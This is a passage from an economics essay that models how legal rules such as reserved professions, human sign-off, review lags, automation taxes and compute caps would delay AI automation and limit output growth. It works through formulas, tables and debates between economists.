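The main objection to all these policies is that they slow useful work. Keeping the permitted share ten percentage points lower would cost up to $5 trillion a year once firms were ready to use everything the law allowed, based on Davidson's estimate of what AI could add to world output. A tax lets firms decide which tasks are worth paying for, whereas a speed limit can hold back valuable uses along with trivial ones. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax can also fail to slow automation if firms treat it as a fee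 and carry on as before. A 7% tax would have roughly this result in the cost table above.

A tax in a single country could also push automation offshore, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge. If one country taxed automated call centres, for example, a bank could buy the same service from a company abroad. They suggest joint action or a charge at the border like those used in carbon policy. To set that charge, customs officials would have to know how far a foreign supplier had automated its work, which governments cannot yet measure at home. Collecting a token tax from the user stops AI companies from avoiding it by moving their data centres, but it would not stop a firm that uses AI from moving its own office.

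Countries without large AI companies also face the threat of trade retaliation. The United States threatened tariffs when European governments introduced taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries the size of the EU could resist such pressure better than one country could.

They also accept that inventive companies tend to move to places with lower taxes. To limit the damage, they would exempt small firms and wait until AI profits were very large before starting the tax. That timing suits a tax meant to raise revenue, but it conflicts with the aim of helping displaced workers. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, most of the tax's benefit comes in the first decade, while people are still looking for new work and cannot borrow.

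## Putting the rules into one model

A model can combine the rules in the earlier sections by asking when a firm would hand a particular task to AI. The version below is an illustration that adds law to the automation function in *GATE*, and its numbers are assumptions unless a source is named. A firm automates a task once four conditions hold:

1. AI is able to do the task.
2. The law does not reserve it for people.
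3. Any review lag has ended.
4. AI still costs less than the worker after compliance costs and tax.

Let e be the share of all tasks that the law reserves for people, and L the review lag in years. For the fourth condition, measure every cost as a fraction of the worker's pay for the task. The cost of running the AI is c, the tax rate on that cost is x, the human time that a sign-off rule requires is h, and all other compliance costs are m. AI is cheaper when

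c × (1 + x) + h + m < 1

Suppose AI costs as much as the worker on the day it becomes able to do the task, and that its cost then halves every year. The firm has to wait d years, where

d = log₂((1 + x) / (1 − h − m))

On its own, a 7% tax delays the firm by five weeks, compliance costs of 5% of pay delay it by four weeks, and a sign-off that takes a quarter of the original time delays it by five months. Together, the three delay it by a little over seven months.

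AI keeps getting cheaper while regulators review it, so the total delay is the longer of L and d, not their sum. With a six-month review on top of the three costs, the firm still waits seven months. Abolishing the review alone would save no time, and abolishing the sign-off rule alone would save only about six weeks, because the firm would still have to wait for the review. Abolishing both would save more than five months. A researcher who studies the repeal of one rule may therefore find almost no effect, even though the rules together cause a real delay.

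Some firms would keep a person in the task even if no rule required it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models computer vision, where each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, and finds that for most tasks worth automating, the cheapest choice is to automate only part of the work. A sign-off rule costs such a firm little or nothing. But in the same model, when many customers share the cost of one AI service, more tasks become worth automating and firms automate more of each. A rule that matches what firms do today could therefore start to restrict them as AI companies sell more of their systems as shared services.

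### What each rule changes

| Rule | What it changes in the model | Effect on the automated share |
|---|---|---|
| Work reserved for licence holders | Reserved share, e | Lowers its final level |
| Entry requirements for a profession | How fast displaced workers can move | None, but output is lower |
| Human sign-off | Human time, h | Delays it, and limits how much of each task gets done |
| Medical device clearance | Review lag, L, for one task | Delays it |
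| Driverless vehicle permits | Review lag in each place | Delays it, or lowers its final level where no permit exists |
| Notice and severance pay | One-off cost per dismissed worker | Delays it in occupied posts |
| EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Compliance cost, m, and human time, h | Delays it, most of all for small providers |
| Safety review before release | Review lag for every task that needs the new model | Delays it |
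| Safety review before internal use | Growth of effective compute | Slows its growth |
| Cap on training compute | Growth of effective compute | Slows its growth |
| Cap on running compute | Number of digital workers | Little, but limits how much of each task gets done |
| Copyright limits on training data | Growth of the automatable share | Slows its growth |
| Automation tax | Tax rate, x | Delays it |
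| Limit on deployment speed | Largest yearly rise in the permitted share | Slows its growth |

Copyright is on the list because a strict reading of copyright law could keep developers from using much of their training data and make AI less profitable to build. Erdil and Besiroglu, then both at Epoch AI, make this point in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). GATE has no input for data, so a modeller would have to add one or slow the growth of effective compute.

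Rules that raise the cost of automation lose their effect over time, while exclusions keep theirs. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes a similar distinction for physical work. While compute is limited, people may keep doing a task because automating it is expensive. If compute grows without limit, they keep only the tasks that the economy cannot do without and that have an infinite cost of automation. An exclusion works like an infinite cost, a tax works like a finite one, and a sign-off rule falls between the two.

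### Reserving a tenth of all tasks

How much an exclusion lowers output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. *GATE* combines tasks with this formula:

labour output = (average of (amount of each task)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ is negative when the elasticity is below 1. For example, an elasticity of 0.5 means that ρ is −1.

Initially, every task has one unit of labour, so labour output is 1. AI then takes over every task except the reserved share e, and supplies unlimited labour for the tasks it does. A very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so the automated tasks contribute nothing to the average and only the reserved tasks limit output.

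If the displaced workers can all move into the reserved tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/e units of labour. The average is then e × (1/e)^ρ, which simplifies to e^(1 − ρ). Raising it to the power 1/ρ gives

limit on labour output = e^(1/ρ − 1)

At an elasticity of 0.5, labour output can rise at most 1/e²-fold, where e is the share of tasks reserved. The limit is 100-fold with 10% of tasks reserved and 16-fold with 25% reserved.

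If nobody can move, each reserved task keeps its one unit of labour. The average is then e, and the limit is e^(1/ρ), or 1/e at the same elasticity. That allows a tenfold rise with 10% reserved and a fourfold rise with 25%. At 10%, barring displaced workers from the reserved professions lowers the limit by a factor of ten.

These are limits on labour output, which GATE combines with capital and land to get total output. If labour output rose 100-fold while capital and land stayed the same, and workers received 60% of income, total output would rise about 16-fold.

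A few reserved tasks matter so much because most of the gain comes from the last tasks to be automated. When workers can move, automating the first 10% of tasks raises labour output by 23%. Going from 80% to 90% raises it from 25 times the original level to 100 times. By then the automated tasks cost almost nothing, so the remaining human work makes up nearly the whole cost of every product. Cutting the reserved share from 10% to 5% would raise the limit from 100 times the original level to 400 times. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the same point about technical obstacles, arguing that growth speeds up only after AI has automated the vast majority of these "weak links".

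The next table adds time. As in the earlier illustration, the automatable share starts at 10% and rises by 24 percentage points a year. Every new task must pass a six-month review, and a tenth of tasks are reserved, spread evenly over those that AI cannot yet do. Firms automate every task they are allowed to, workers can move, and the elasticity is 0.5.

| Year | Automated share, no rules | Automated share, both rules | Limit on labour output, no rules | Limit on labour output, both rules |
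|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 21% | 2.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 58% | 42% | 5.7 times | 3.0 times |
| 3 | 82% | 63% | 31 times | 7.4 times |
| 4 | 100% | 85% | No human limit | 43 times |
| 5 | 100% | 90% | No human limit | 100 times |

The rules lower the limit by less than a third in the first year, but by three-quarters in the third year. The effect of a fixed set of rules therefore grows steeply as automation nears completion, and evidence from the early years will understate it.

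### When the limit starts to matter

The limits in the table assume that AI supplies unlimited labour for every automated task, which is far from true today. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI adds only nine times the original labour to each task, even full automation raises output just tenfold. Reserving a tenth of tasks for people would then not reduce output, provided workers could move between tasks. Once everyone had moved into the reserved tasks, each would have ten times its original labour, and digital workers would supply ten times the original labour to every other task.

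Reserving a share e of tasks for people therefore limits output only when there are more than (1 − e)/e digital workers per human worker. That threshold is nine if the law reserves 10% of tasks and three if it reserves 25%. With GATE's 3.6 billion human workers, a threshold of nine means about 32 billion digital workers, far above Epoch AI's estimate of at most 171 million frontier agents by the end of 2027.

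If nobody can move into the reserved professions, the reservation holds back output from the start. Nine digital workers for each person would then raise labour output a little more than fivefold instead of tenfold. Lehr and Restrepo's data on routine jobs suggest that workers move slowly, so for some time, making it quicker to qualify for a reserved profession may raise output more than opening the profession to AI.

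The model can treat a task that requires human sign-off as a fraction of a reserved task. At an elasticity of 0.5, that fraction is √h, where h is the share of the original human time the task still needs. A check that takes a quarter of the original time therefore counts as half a reserved task. Suppose the law reserves 10% of tasks and requires such a check on another 20%. The economy then has the same limit as if 20% of tasks were reserved, which is 25-fold, compared with 100-fold under the 10% reservation alone. Such sign-off rules are milder than exclusions, but they could matter as much if legislators applied them to twice as many tasks.

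*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds a growth model in which AI labour adds to production only to the extent that people, whose time is limited, can verify it. This constraint would hold to some degree even without any law, because customers also want to know whether the work is right.

The human time may even grow as AI improves. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) argues that when AI moves from single decisions to whole workflows, regulated firms may need a person to approve the work at more points. An old statute can also exclude AI even if no legislator intended it. India's Motor Vehicles Act of 1988 requires a driver to keep a vehicle under "effective control", which legal commentators think rules out self-driving cars.

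### How much depends on the elasticity

The limits change greatly with the elasticity, and economists disagree about its value:

| Elasticity | 10% reserved, workers move | 10% reserved, workers cannot move | 25% reserved, workers move | 25% reserved, workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 times | 1.8 times | 5.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.45 | 66 times | 6.6 times | 12 times | 3.1 times |
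| 0.5 | 100 times | 10 times | 16 times | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 316 times | 32 times | 32 times | 8 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87. At the top of that range, the formula gives a limit in the tens of millions, and they warn that assuming unlimited AI labour exaggerates the gains in such cases. Their range also comes from research on how easily American firms substitute capital for labour, not on how easily one task replaces another.

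The lowest value in the table comes from Jones and Tonetti's more pessimistic forecast in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), which studied American growth sector by sector and concluded that weak links will limit the effects of AI. Bayesian Investor's critical reply, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), gives their elasticity as 0.2 and attributes most of the slow growth in their forecast to this value. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that they expect AI to make output only about 4% higher by 2040. With an elasticity of 0.2, AI could raise labour output by only 40% in an economy where a quarter of tasks are reserved and workers cannot move.

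Jones and Tonetti's history also helps estimate the loss from keeping machines out of a single task. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. If that continued, keeping a person in the task for 20 years would forgo a productivity improvement of about 80%.

The economists Benzell and Fradkin object to using a single elasticity. In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell says that GATE requires one number for how well any task substitutes for any other, even trimming a hedge and driving a bus. The objection is particularly strong for exclusions, because their effect depends on which tasks the law reserves. People can replace a therapist with a general chatbot or a friend, but nothing can replace a judge's ruling in a lawsuit. A better model would give each group of reserved tasks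 its own elasticity, but nobody has estimated these.

A simpler approach treats the share of tasks that AI can take over as fixed. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) does this to test whether AI could fund transfers to the whole population even if it never took over more work than it can do now. The same set-up would also work for a rule that permanently excludes AI from some tasks. It keeps the labour on each remaining task constant, as in the columns where workers cannot move.

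### Evasion, accidents and trust

The model so far assumes that everyone obeys the rules and that the rules never change. Leakage, meaning reserved work that goes to AI anyway, is easier to add than rule changes. If a fraction y of the reserved work leaks, the reserved share falls from e to e × (1 − y). If a tenth of the work is reserved and half of that leaks, the limit at an elasticity of 0.5 rises from 100 to 400.

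Leakage will probably rise as automation spreads, because the reward for breaking an exclusion grows while most penalties are fixed in dollars. With a tenth of tasks reserved and unlimited AI labour for the rest, an hour of reserved work is worth 100 times as much as before automation. Suppose regulators catch one violation in 20 and impose the Illinois maximum of $10,000. The expected penalty is $500, so a company that cares only about money will break the rule whenever it gains more than that. A modeller could let y rise with the value of an hour of reserved work relative to the expected penalty.

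The same increase in value gives licence holders more reason to defend the rule. If nobody else could enter the reserved professions, the tenth of workers who hold those jobs would earn all the income from labour, and could pay for a lot of lobbying and many lawsuits against companies that evaded the law. The displaced workers would have reason to oppose the rule, and there would be nine times as many of them. The formula can't be used to predict which group would win.

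Accidents can lead regulators to tighten rules, as happened when Waymo lost access to California's freeways. A modeller could add a yearly chance of such an event that rises with the amount of work AI does. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that regulators suspend AI from a fifth of all tasks for 12 months. On average this lowers the permitted share by only two percentage points, but that average hides most of the damage. If AI was doing 90% of tasks, the suspension would cut the limit on labour output from 100 to 11, even if people could return to the suspended tasks at once. Regulators would know how much output would be lost in a broad suspension, so they might act only against the system that failed.

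Rules can also speed up adoption by making products safer or easier to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that in fields where mistakes endanger people, AI spreads decades after its invention, and that safety is a major reason. A review that settled buyers' doubts could therefore shorten a delay much longer than the review itself.

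Suppose that firms take five years on average to adopt a system without review, and four years on average after a six-month review. The reviewed system starts later but overtakes the other after two and a half years. If review cut the average only to four and three-quarter years, catching up would take ten years. No study has measured how much review shortens adoption, so a modeller should run the calculation with and without this effect.

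### Estimating the parameters

Some of these numbers are easy to find. Tax rates are in the statutes, and regulators publish the dates they clear products. But those dates leave out products that companies never submitted and, as with California's trucks, the years spent writing the rule. To measure how long a human sign-off takes, researchers have to time people at work, as they have done with radiologists. Those people should be using current software, since the time needed to check a draft depends on how good the draft is.

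Estimating the reserved share requires a list of tasks and a reading of the law. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) provides such a list but does not analyze the law. It uses 2,087 work activities from O*NET, an American database that describes 923 occupations. Four open language models scored each activity from 0 to 3 for how well AI can do it and from 1 to 5 for the harm a failure could cause. These scores determine an automation index between 0 and 1. An activity whose failure could kill someone or bankrupt the company gets 0, however capable the AI is. One whose failure could lead to a lawsuit gets at most 0.3, and only activities with low risk and full technical readiness get 1.

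Only 41 of the 923 occupations scored 0.6 or higher, and data scientists scored highest at 0.71. Just over half scored below 0.3. Gao and Huang also ran a "strict regulation" version in which every activity with a risk of 4 or 5 gets 0. The scores fell, but the occupations stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

That stability helps little here, because an economic model needs the size of the reserved share, not a ranking. The size depends on the cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which Gao and Huang call heuristic. They suggest replacing these with figures based on insurance settlements, which would measure the cost of liability better. But those figures would not show which tasks the law reserves, since a legislature can leave a dangerous task unregulated or require a licence for a fairly safe one.

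A more serious problem is that the technical score mixes up the automatable share and the permitted share. The models were instructed to give 0 to work that involves "critical moral and legal final decisions", so an activity can score 0 for ability because the law requires a person to do it. Dishwashers and oral surgeons both have an index of 0. Changing the law might let AI do more of the surgeon's work, such as planning an operation, but not more of the dishwasher's, which requires better robots.

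Other choices push the scores down further. A task gets the score of its lowest-scoring activity, so a five-step task gets 0 if one step is too dangerous, even if AI could do the other four. The four models were small ones from 2024, and Gao and Huang expect the technical scores to need updating within 6 to 12 months. People with legal responsibility may also see more risk than the models' scores reflect. A panel of 31 experts checked 100 activities, and where the models' scores differed most, its management and legal members gave risk scores 0.35 points higher on average. Gao and Huang left the models' scores unchanged because their formula already penalises high risk.

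For a better estimate, lawyers could record, state by state, whether the law reserves each of the same 2,087 activities, requires a sign-off for it or does neither. Weighting the activities by pay would give e and the share of work that needs a sign-off. The most credible evidence for the size of a rule's effect would come from comparing places where the work is the same but the law differs, such as either side of the Arizona-California border for driverless trucks.

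Some parameters will remain guesses, especially the elasticity and future leakage. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) handles this kind of uncertainty by simulating a task model over wide ranges of values to find results that hold across them. In the table above, the result that an exclusion matters more when workers cannot change jobs holds at every elasticity, while the 100-fold limit holds at only one.

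### Whether law or firms set the pace

Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "unlikely" that regulation of AI training and deployment will block explosive growth, which they define as world output growing more than 30% a year. They put the chance of such growth by the end of the century at about even. They argue that AI that could replace most human labour would be worth so much that governments would hesitate to restrict it and firms would work hard to get around any restrictions. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would also make AI easier to train in secret. They expect control of AI to resemble the regulation of nuclear power less than it resembles nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

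Their historical example is England's attempt to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers anyway from the 1780s to the 1840s, by which time the government had come to see the bans as futile and repealed them.

The example is good evidence about leakage across borders, which matters for caps on training compute and limits on chip exports. It is weaker evidence about exclusions, because England never banned the machines from its own mills. A smuggler had to get past customs once, but a hospital that let software read mammograms alone would have to hide it from patients, insurers and inspectors every day. However, the reward for breaking the mammography rule has been small so far, and Erdil and Besiroglu's argument is about much larger rewards.

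Erdil and Besiroglu's formula also supports their position on exclusions. With 10% of tasks reserved and an elasticity of 0.5, labour output could grow by 30% a year for more than 17 years before reaching the 100-fold limit. Even if workers could not move, it could grow at that rate for almost nine years. To prevent explosive growth altogether, an exclusion would have to cover much more work, or tasks with no substitutes. But Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether regulation could hold growth near its historical rate for several decades. They accept that regulation may delay the effects of AI, and even a delay of a few years would greatly affect the pace.

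Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They count regulation as one bottleneck among several, along with professional norms, organisational inertia and political opposition. They think all of these can change. If clinical trials hold up new medicines, for instance, they want to know how to make trials faster. They also criticise bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars for protecting the status quo at the expense of progress.

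Both sides therefore doubt that law alone will decide the outcome. Erdil and Besiroglu think the gains from AI will eventually overwhelm the rules. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, many firms will reorganise so slowly that the rules will restrict little in the meantime.

The illustration can represent this difference as the time firms take to automate a task once they are able and allowed to. AI becomes able to do every task after 3.75 years. If firms took ten years on average, they would have automated about 25% of tasks by then, and reserving a tenth of all tasks for people would lower that figure by less than two percentage points. If they took six months, they would have automated 88%, and the same exclusion would lower that by about nine points.

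The best evidence would come from work that no rule restricts, such as translation, bookkeeping and most programming. If firms hand over these tasks within months of AI being able to do them reliably, organisational change is not the main obstacle, and rules will have a large effect wherever they apply. If most firms still use people for them five years later, Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace. New companies have no old organisation to change, so if they grow quickly at the expense of established firms, slow reorganisation inside the older firms will matter less.

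A second test is how quickly automation rises after a government permits it. If it jumps soon after companies get their permits, the rule had been holding it back, while a slow rise means something else was limiting it. Driverless trucks in California and Vara's mammogram software in Europe are early cases.

Testing Erdil and Besiroglu's claim that strong incentives defeat rules requires following the tasks the law reserves for people as everything else gets cheaper, which neither observation does. If they are right, governments will grant waivers or repeal the exclusions when pay for reserved work rises sharply, and evasion will increase where they don't. If pay for such work rose tenfold and the exclusions still held in many countries for a decade, with little evasion, their comparison with England's machinery bans would look wrong. Slow growth in 2026 is not evidence against their claim,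 because their forecast concerns AI that can replace people in most tasks.
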